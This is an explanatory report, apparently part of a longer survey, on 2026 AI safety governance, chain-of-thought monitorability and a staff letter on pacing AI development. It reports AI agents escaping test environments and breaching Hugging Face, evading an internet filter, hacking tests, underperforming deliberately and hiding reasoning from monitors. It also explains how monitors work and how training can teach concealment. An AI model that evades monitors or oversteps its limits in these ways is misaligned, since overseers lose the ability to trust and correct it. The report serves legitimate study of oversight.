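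Computing power for safety research is a continuing expense. OpenAI could not use the superalignment team's chips to train or run products, and managers would have had to accept that tradeoff every month. Fewer employees had a personal stake in the team's budget, and the people best placed to defend it had resigned. Leike soon joined Anthropic and Sutskever started his own company, so OpenAI could not have restored the original team by reversing its decision.

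Some of the research continued without the team. Korbak and Balesni studied the monitorability of OpenAI's models until they were dismissed in 2026. A single team may not be the best way to organise such work, and spreading it through the company could in principle bring safety researchers closer to the models that matter. But a separate team with a fixed share of computing power would have made cuts easier to notice, at least for its members.

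Reporting channels fall between these two cases. A hotline and a written policy are cheap, and a law can require them. Investigating a warning properly or delaying a product because of it costs more, and a company can keep the hotline open without doing either.

OpenAI would also find it hard to restore the exit terms in secret, because every departing employee would have to see them, and after 2024 at least one would probably tell a reporter. It could cut the computing power for safety research more quietly, because no one would have to sign anything.

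## What became of researchers' call to keep model reasoning readable?

In July 2025 researchers from several rival companies asked developers to measure how well an observer can follow a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when training and releasing models. This was easier to check than OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research. OpenAI did much of what they asked. In September 2026 its tests showed a substantial fall in how well an observer could follow a model's reasoning, and it published the result but still released the model.

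### Why overseers read the chain of thought

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, information normally passes once through the model's layers, which perform a series of calculations. If a problem needs more steps than the layers can perform, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person does long division on paper. Since 2024, developers have trained models to do this at length before they answer.

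*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gave two reasons why overseers can learn from a model's written reasoning. On hard problems, a standard model needs the text as working memory, so some of its reasoning has to appear there. On easier problems, models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, though this reason is less dependable because further training could remove the tendency.

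Suppose a coding agent deletes a test that its program keeps failing. Its actions alone may not reveal whether it deleted the test as outdated or to make a broken program look finished, but its chain of thought might. Models have written "Let's hack" in their chain of thought before exploiting a flaw in a test. An automated monitor, usually another model, can read that text and alert a person.

OpenAI has since replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But OpenAI built the system after it knew what had happened. The system also examines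 the agents' actions and internal activity as well as their chain of thought, so the replay does not show how much the chain of thought contributed.

Monitoring also works only where it is switched on. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research had examined an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring system and found that it may have left unreviewed about 10 percent of the internal coding traffic it should have covered between May and July.

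Even a complete and readable record would not prove that a model is safe. A model can do some reasoning inside its layers without writing it down, so a chain of thought that looks harmless may leave out reasoning that matters for safety.

### How training and design can hide the reasoning

Reasoning models learn largely by reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards correct answers. This training favours any text that helps the model reach a correct answer, whether or not people can understand it. Korbak and Balesni's paper warned that with much more of this training, the text could drift from ordinary English.

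Grading the chain of thought itself is a more direct danger. If an automated grader deducts points whenever an agent writes that it is going to cheat, the agent can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. Both get the same score, so the developer may see fewer such statements and wrongly conclude that the agent has become more honest. Similar pressure can arise indirectly when training rewards final answers that look good to people. The model may also learn to make its chain of thought look good, because the same weights produce both.

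Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that OpenAI aims to avoid applying "strong optimization pressure directly to chains-of-thought". The company has not promised that no grader will ever see the chain of thought. It said only that it was "fairly confident" there had been no significant direct grading in its latest flagship model. Weak or accidental pressure could still have occurred, and outsiders could not detect it without access to training records.

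The model's design also affects how much of its reasoning can be monitored. If information can pass through some of its layers again before the model writes the next token, the model can do more reasoning without leaving any text for a monitor to read.

### What the researchers asked for

When the paper came out, Tomek Korbak worked at the UK's AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. They were therefore not AI company employees when they led the project, although both later joined OpenAI, which dismissed them in October 2026. Many of their co-authors did work for frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of them. All wrote as individuals, and they made three requests of developers:

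1. Develop effective tests of monitorability and converge on standard ones.
2. Publish the results in system cards, with the methods and limitations.
3. Consider the scores, alongside other safety evidence, when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

In their third request, which is cautious, Korbak and colleagues suggested that a developer might return to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training. They also suggested that a company considering a design without a readable chain of thought might weigh whether to proceed and then explain its decision in the system card. They accepted that a developer could reasonably give up a little monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment.

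The researchers had a good reason to keep the request flexible, because some ways of supervising a model's reasoning might make it safer, and a strict promise to leave the chain of thought alone would rule them out. But the request set no score at which a company should stop, so a developer could discuss a bad result, release the model anyway, and still have done what was asked.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

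OpenAI researchers introduced 13 evaluations across 24 task environments in a December 2025 paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*. In each evaluation, one model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The researchers then compare the monitor's answer with what is known to be true.

The questions fall into three kinds. In an intervention test, the researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. In a process test, they use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and ask the monitor which steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, they ask the monitor about a fact about the result that they can establish separately. For example, if a program passes the tests for an impossible task,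 the model must have cheated, and the monitor should find evidence of it.

The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of cheating that the monitor catches by the share of honest work that it clears. A monitor that catches 90 percent of cheating and clears 80 percent of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. A monitor that flags everything as cheating catches all of it but clears no honest work, so it scores zero.

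Intervention tests need a correction because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it gives that answer in 6 of 30 runs without the hint and 24 of 30 with it. The hint has raised the rate by 60 percentage points, from 20 to 80 percent, so it accounts for about three quarters (60/80) of the hinted answers. The score takes this ratio into account.

Chance can also make a useless hint look effective. Guan and colleagues found that this had made monitorability seem to collapse late in one training run in the original paper. The model had mostly stopped responding to the intervention, so the monitor had nothing real to detect. They now use 60 percent of the runs to decide whether an intervention has a clear effect and the rest to calculate the score. OpenAI withholds the result if fewer than a tenth of the problems pass that first check.

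The tests have mostly supported the case for reading the chain of thought. Monitors that can read it do substantially better than monitors that see only actions and final answers, and longer chains are generally easier to monitor.

In April 2026 OpenAI released most of the datasets and the code for the score so that other developers could report results. It added scores to the system cards of four earlier models and promised to include them for future frontier reasoning models. The promise lasts only as long as OpenAI considers monitorability "an important layer" of its safety strategy.

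The July 2025 paper may have encouraged this work, but some of the people who made the request also worked on the April release. They include Pachocki and Bowen Baker, an OpenAI researcher and one of the paper's senior authors. Pachocki says OpenAI has worked to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring since its first reasoning models, so the company might have developed similar tests without the paper.

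### Adoption by other developers

Within two months, Google DeepMind researchers used the released tests on DiffusionGemma, one of the company's models. It drafts a large block of text at once and revises it repeatedly, passing along numerical information that people cannot read directly. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) found the model about as monitorable as a conventional Gemma model. They left out several datasets because at least one of the models did not respond enough to the intervention. DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the only released outcome-property test, so a monitor had no misbehavior to detect.

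That was a research paper, but the 2025 request was for scores in system cards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) comes closer, since it is the main report on a new model and includes results from the released tests. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have adopted OpenAI's tests in their system cards, though they may measure monitorability in other ways.

Researchers haven't agreed on one measure either. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed a method that requires fewer resources, in which any capable language model rates how legible the text is and how much of the reasoning it covers. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) used a score from a different test suite, MonitorBench. Results from these methods are not interchangeable, so a customer or regulator could not use them to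 rank models from different companies.

### The fall with Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. The size of the change depended on what the monitor could read.

| What the monitor could read | Astra compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol |
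|---|---|
| Chain of thought, without actions | Less monitorable at most lengths; the gap narrows when Astra writes more |
| Actions and outputs, without chain of thought | More monitorable |
| Both | Less monitorable at most lengths |

Most of the fall in the first row occurred because Astra wrote less. Its chains of thought were shorter and sometimes empty, and they often omitted the evidence a monitor needed. On two tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even when the researchers compared chains of equal length. It sometimes gave reasons that sounded independent for answers that the researchers' intervention had influenced.

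The improvement in the second row is only partly good news. In some tests, Astra acknowledged in its final answers that it had used a hint. In another, it scored better because it was worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at hiding a violation, although it was no less likely to try.

OpenAI had also been tracking whether models could control what they wrote in their chains of thought. For instance, a model might be told to solve a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. Overseers want models to fail at this, because a model that can follow such an instruction may also be able to leave out evidence of misbehaviour. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in only 0.3 percent of chains about 10,000 characters long, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. OpenAI called such low scores "good news".

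The September results were worse. Among reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. These figures are not directly comparable with the March figure, because longer chains are harder to control.

Astra could also solve harder problems without a written chain of thought. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write any reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol could solve problems that would take a person up to 3.6 minutes, and Astra could solve problems that would take up to 30.9 minutes. This weakens the stronger of the two reasons for optimism in 2025, because a model with this ability has less need to write out its reasoning.

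Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when researchers told it to, and did so much more often than its predecessor. In some tests, information that a monitor was present was enough to make it write less. Monitors that could also see its actions caught most attempts at sabotage but were poor at detecting deliberate underperformance. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the risk may mostly involve tasks it can do without a chain of thought.

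OpenAI released Astra because its tests showed that the model respected safety and security limits more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The company regards a model's underlying alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. If Astra does misbehave less, it could be safer overall despite being harder to monitor.

However, a model that realises it is being tested may behave better than it would in normal use. In Apollo Research's tests, Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI also ran other tests, including a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, so its case did not depend on Apollo's results. But less readable reasoning makes any such evidence harder to interpret,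 because researchers are less likely to see why the model behaved well.

### Did the new design cause it?

The dispute about Astra's design began when The Information reported on the design two days before the system card appeared. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, described the technique as "recurrent depth" or a "looped Transformer". The model sends information through a block of layers more than once before writing the next token. According to Understanding AI, a model with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers while using less memory. Kahn wrote that in some studies looped models matched standard ones while using 50 to 90 percent less computing power, so companies have a strong commercial reason to use them.

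Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. That overstated how firm the line was. The 2025 paper named such designs as a threat to monitorability, but it recommended only that developers consider whether to proceed and that they document their decision.

Pachocki answered that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. He also said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That suggests Astra does not do vastly more computation between tokens than a model from 2023. But it does not show how Astra compares with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced, and looping every layer twice would by itself double the depth.

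OpenAI says it is quite confident that the design did not cause the rise in Astra's control over its chain of thought. The reason the model can work without one is less clear. Understanding AI suggested that more capable models may naturally write less, but that looping probably contributed. It cited an independent test in which Astra had 8.6 times better odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought than the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. If greater capability were the only reason, other leading models would probably be closer behind, though differences in training could also explain the gap. Korbak had been working on the cause of the fall in monitorability before his dismissal.

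Kahn reported that some critics worried less about Astra than about OpenAI making looping normal and competitors taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. This concern holds even if Pachocki is right about Astra.

### The push for a standard across companies

If only one company avoids looping, it may have to charge more for a similar model, which is the main argument for a common rule. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, publicly urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. He said it needed "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will.

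In their October letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that The Information's article had undermined their own work on limits across companies. They argued that OpenAI and its competitors should not proceed with developments that further reduce monitorability as long as companies rely on it for safety, which was much more than the 2025 paper had asked for. They also quoted Pachocki as wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorable architectures", so he and his former colleagues at least agreed about the danger.

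Such a standard could set a minimum test score or limit a model's design. A minimum score would address monitorability directly, but a company learns the final score only after paying to train the model, and the score also depends on the monitor and on how much the model writes. A design limit could apply before training begins. One candidate measure is opaque serial depth, the longest sequence of calculations a model can perform without an intermediate result that people can interpret.

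Even that measure depends on a judgement about what people can interpret. Engels and colleagues calculated that DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth was 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma model if its intermediate states counted as unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they counted as readable. They found evidence for the lower figure. A company that wanted to pass a limit would have an incentive to argue that its model's intermediate states were readable. Outsiders could check that claim only if the company shared design details it normally keeps secret.

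No company appears to have announced a common standard on monitorability by early December 2026. On 3 December the White House met six companies that had signed a voluntary accord on oversight in September, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoting the White House statement in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), reported that the companies agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also promised to announce a timetable by the end of December for technical controls that monitor their models' alignment. Those controls might include reading the chain of thought, but the quoted text does not require companies to keep it readable.

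OpenAI has gone beyond acknowledging the problem by publishing a measure, the third rung on the ladder of effects. The AI Security Institute has also independently tested some related abilities. But outsiders cannot repeat the full evaluation, because OpenAI withheld some datasets and does not always let evaluators see the chain of thought. Apollo could see Astra's chain of thought for two days but could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's.

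The measure did not bind the decision to release Astra. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it would "not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It named no score, test or date, but said it would share more about its approach in the coming months. To make the limit binding, OpenAI would have to state what result would lead it to withhold a model, and do so before it knew the next model's score.

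## What did the July 2026 staff letter ask for, and who answered?

Korbak, Balesni and their co-authors made their 2025 request to AI developers. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies instead asked the US government to help create tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), did not ask anyone to slow down yet. It came a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

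### The letter, clause by clause

The signers began by saying that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this was not guaranteed. Their main premise was that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If a model could do the work of the people who built it, a company could run thousands of copies to build a better model, then use that model to build the next one. The signers admitted that nobody can easily predict how much this would speed up AI progress, and claimed only "a real risk" that AI would improve faster than people could learn to understand or control it.

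This premise was easy to sign because it describes what companies believe, and it would still be true if the companies were wrong.

In the next clause, the signers wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another. If it stops alone for three months, it gives up its lead, and its rival may build the same dangerous system anyway. If both stop together, the gap stays the same, but each needs to know that the other has really stopped.

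The claim about countries is more doubtful than the claim about companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimated that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. One way they follow it is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, so the gap might barely change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. If these estimates are right, the United States could slow down without first reaching agreement with China. The estimates depend heavily on how much Chinese progress comes from following American companies, which is hard to measure.

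The signers wrote that the world lacks the means to pace AI progress across the frontier, and they asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They gave no examples of these tools and named no agency, budget, deadline or danger level. A technical tool might be a way to check what a data centre's chips are doing without exposing the owner's secrets, and a governance tool might be an agreement on who can order a slowdown and when.

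They also said the request built on existing work to monitor new models. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi read this as a pitch to the White House, which would find it easier to extend a current policy than to start a new one.

### Preparing to slow down versus slowing down

In *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold wrote for CNN that staff had urged the government to slow AI development, but the letter's text does not support that. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, correctly described the letter as a request to make sure the option to slow development exists later.

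The distinction allowed people with very different views to sign. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but failing to plan for one would be negligent. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that the world was in "a deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow down. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought governments might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A fourth OpenAI signer, who posts as viemccoy, opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause.

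The signers also disagreed about whether tools for pacing would work and who should build them. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a planned approach over a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

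The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders want to prepare for a slowdown, but not that they want one now. Only 76 of the 1,171 people who had signed by 29 July had published a comment on the site, so most signers' views are unknown beyond the letter's text.

### Who organised and signed it

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. Encode had sponsored California's SB 53, so some of the organisers were experienced campaigners.

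Many signers were senior. Anthropic's included Dario Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah. OpenAI's included Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer. Google's included Anca Dragan, its head of AI safety and alignment, and Jasjeet Sekhon, who leads strategy at Google DeepMind. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist, also signed. According to Thezvi, xAI was the only company conspicuously missing.

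### What share of staff signed?

The researcher Andrew Trask counted signatures on the first evening by searching the letter's website for company names. He compared the counts with each company's employee count on LinkedIn, and thezvi reproduced his figures. The last two columns below are invented, because nobody appears to have published a count of researchers alone. They assume that 80 percent of signers are researchers, and that researchers make up either 40 or 20 percent of staff.

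| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share of all staff | Share of researchers, if 40% of staff | Share of researchers, if 20% of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 19.6% | 39.2% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% | 8.3% | 16.7% |

The share of researchers who signed is the share of all staff who signed, multiplied by 80 percent and divided by the proportion of staff who are researchers. If researchers are 20 percent of staff, the share of researchers who signed is four times the share of all staff. The 546 signatures could therefore include a tenth of Anthropic's staff and two fifths of its researchers.

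The share of researchers who signed is the better measure of informed opinion, because researchers are better placed than sales staff to judge whether AI can soon do AI research. The share of all staff who signed is a better guide to how much trouble a company would face if it ignored them.

Even the first four columns are approximate. A text search can count a signer twice if the site repeats their employer beside a comment. LinkedIn profiles can be out of date, and some employees have none. The Google row is the least reliable because Trask counted a group of 10,219 people, far fewer than Google employs, and several prominent signers listed their employer only as Google. If some of the 199 signers work outside that group, the share of the group that signed is lower than 1.9 percent.

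These were also early figures. OpenAI's count later rose to 394, or 3.8 percent of the same headcount, and the total passed 1,300.

### What a letter signed by the boss shows about staff

Half of the signatures Trask counted came from Anthropic, which had only about a fifth of the staff. Its employees may be more worried than other companies' staff, but they also had less to fear from signing, because their chief executive had signed and the company had endorsed the letter. Some may have hoped to please a manager. Anthropic's signatories risked much less than the four OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter anonymously in 2024 while still at the company.

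Most of Anthropic's staff did not sign the letter, but that does not show that they disagreed with Amodei. Many may not have seen it by the first evening, or may dislike signing anything. An anonymous survey of randomly chosen employees would be a much better way to measure how many agreed with him.

So many executives signed the letter that nobody can treat it as pressure from staff on their employers. One reader of thezvi's post argued that employee letters work when they pressure management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Sam Altman's return in 2023. This letter was meant to change US policy, which the reader thought much less likely to succeed. But the executives' signatures may help persuade a government, because officials can't dismiss the request as the view of a few unhappy employees.

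### How the companies and critics responded

Anthropic said it supported the letter and pointed to its own research on self-improving AI. OpenAI said AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. The company also said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. On the day the letter came out, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond to CNN.

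These endorsements required little of the companies, because the signers had asked the government to act. Neither company promised money, staff or access to its data centres for developing the tools.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gave the most detailed assessment. It noted that the signers had given no specific justification for their claims, and it examined three of those claims.

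- Companies are close to fully automating AI research. IFP found empirical support for rapid progress towards this, but considerable uncertainty about how much it would speed up AI development.
- Automation would pose serious risks. IFP thought this plausible but hard to evaluate. Dangerous abilities might arrive before anyone had built defences against them, people might lose control of models, and one company might gain too much power from models it kept to itself.
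- The option to pace is a good way to deal with these risks. IFP's answer was that it depends on how governments do it, because "pacing" is vague enough to cover many policies.

IFP proposed a narrower definition. The government would identify the kinds of automated research likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move people and chips from that research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Development paced in this way could still be much faster than it is today, so it might not be the slowdown Gao and Carroll had in mind.

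IFP also argued that if a disaster happened before the government had prepared, politicians under pressure might choose a crude response, such as a ban on new data centres. That reason to prepare should appeal to people who doubt the danger. IFP made 23 recommendations, including building a data centre whose use outsiders can verify and giving at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body.

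Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to be catastrophic, thought the signers were too timid. In a clause-by-clause commentary that thezvi quoted at length, he objected to the opening line. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge would probably collapse, they would not begin a joint statement by promising better commutes. He also doubted that security measures or oversight could contain AI that improves itself, and would have asked for the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

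Thezvi preferred Soares's wording but thought the word "stop" would have driven away many signers. He was probably right, given what Sawyer and viemccoy wrote. The organisers got more than a thousand people, including executives, to sign by leaving open the question the signers disagreed on most.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Five months before Amodei and Kaplan signed the letter, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause development on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy had included that promise. Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

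The new policy and the letter rest on the same argument, that a company falls behind its rivals if it stops alone, so Amodei's signature is consistent with what his company had done. A critic could still call the argument convenient, because it lets a company praise slowing down in principle while waiting for a government to make everyone do it. A company could best answer that criticism by slowing down voluntarily.

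### The pauses that followed

OpenAI and Anthropic paused several times over the next four months, though mostly to repair safeguards. OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's September pause in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

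| Announced | Company | What it paused | Duration | Reason or trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks; its largest planned training run waited until 28 August | The Hugging Face incident and the need for stronger controls |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Work on alignment and security, after its models had breached three organisations during tests |
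| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards | An agent in training had evaded an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better protection of model weights and better alignment |

The Associated Press instead linked the September pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Reuters reported at the time that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

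The letter probably did not cause the August and September pauses. Its signers had not asked for a pause, and each one followed incidents that gave the companies their own strong reason to stop. The pauses also were not pacing in the letter's sense, because no company made its pause depend on what a competitor did.

Anthropic's November delay is closer to what the signers wanted. Amodei wrote in the essay announcing it that no safety incident had prompted the decision, according to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, for example. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reported that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety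 and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic's smaller research projects continued, which would make up some of the lost time.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. It also found that Anthropic had disclosed the delay to investors in October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. That disclosure makes the delay more credible, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but it also makes the November announcement less new than the headlines suggested.

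In the discussion under StanislavKrym's post, one reader suspected that Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that a fake pause would be so serious that an employee would expose it. Without outside verification, the public depends partly on staff to expose a fake pause, and anyone who did so would face the usual risks of speaking out.

These pauses show that a company can slow down alone for several weeks despite competition, but not that it could do so for a year. The tools the signers asked for would matter most in a slowdown that long.

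### Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on pacing, though members of both parties had proposed restrictions on AI. In mid-September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

A week later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Their bill would also require companies to pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules existed, according to the Associated Press's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The government could break up companies that disobeyed, and executives could go to prison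 for decades. Sanders plans to revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

The letter's signers asked for the ability to slow down. The bill from Sanders and Casar goes much further and would order a pause and a permanent ban.

Amodei's November essay falls between the two. He asked Congress for mandatory testing, evaluators embedded in companies, and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to help build the next. He also wanted the government to be able to halt development temporarily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. But he considered a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Casar answered that "Blog posts are nice" but laws are better, according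 to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Hours after the essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

The November elections made legislation more likely. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. If they all supported a bill, they would need four more senators to overcome a filibuster. They would need 11 more senators and up to 40 more House members to override a veto by President Trump, who opposes pacing. Wiblin expects Congress to start with popular measures such as whistleblower protection and incident reporting, or to attach provisions to bills that are hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill.

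Lawmakers have not agreed on what to pass, or on whether a federal law should override state laws, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). It listed federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and a "kill switch" among the leading proposals.

Wiblin judged that the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation had done the most to build support in Congress for action, and he did not mention the letter. This is one commentator's opinion, but it suggests that Coxon's blunt resignation may have influenced lawmakers more than the letter's careful request, which had over a thousand signatures.

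### The White House and China

The Trump administration has dealt with AI companies mainly through voluntary promises. Altman, Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed an accord with Trump in September. The accord provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety. Trump described his approach as "self-policing", according to the Associated Press. Auditors could one day help verify a slowdown, but the companies did not agree to develop tools for a slowdown.

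Washington's talks with Beijing came closest to the international effort the letter requested. In late September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that they also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* added that they planned to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared test methods could help with pacing, because two countries can't agree to stop at a dangerous capability unless they measure it the same way.

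Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Chinese state news agency reported only a broader remark by Xi about keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Neither leader is known to have proposed tools for slowing AI development.

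Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He came close to refusing the signers' request, although he also said "we have to watch it".

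## Has the call to pace AI development produced working measures?

In the July 2026 staff letter, employees asked for tools for pacing AI development but named no quantity that anyone could track. Without such a measure, two companies that agree to slow down can't tell whether either has done so. Four efforts in 2026 made some progress towards one. Academic researchers listed possible metrics in March, and Anthropic published an index of its own automation in September. In November METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and OpenAI proposed a common score for the whole industry.

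### What a measure has to do

If two companies agree not to go beyond a certain level of capability until safety research catches up, the measure they use should meet five requirements.

1. It is comparable. The same figure means the same thing at both companies, so neither stops while the other continues with a stronger model.
2. It is timely. The companies get the figure before they have built or used the model they were worried about.
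3. It is hard to game. A company can't improve its figure without changing the thing the figure stands for.
4. It is open to outside checking. Competitors have little reason to take each other's word.
5. It has a threshold. The companies decide in advance which value calls for action, and what the action is.

These requirements conflict. Outside checks take time, and the details an outsider needs to verify a figure may also show a competitor how to develop AI faster.

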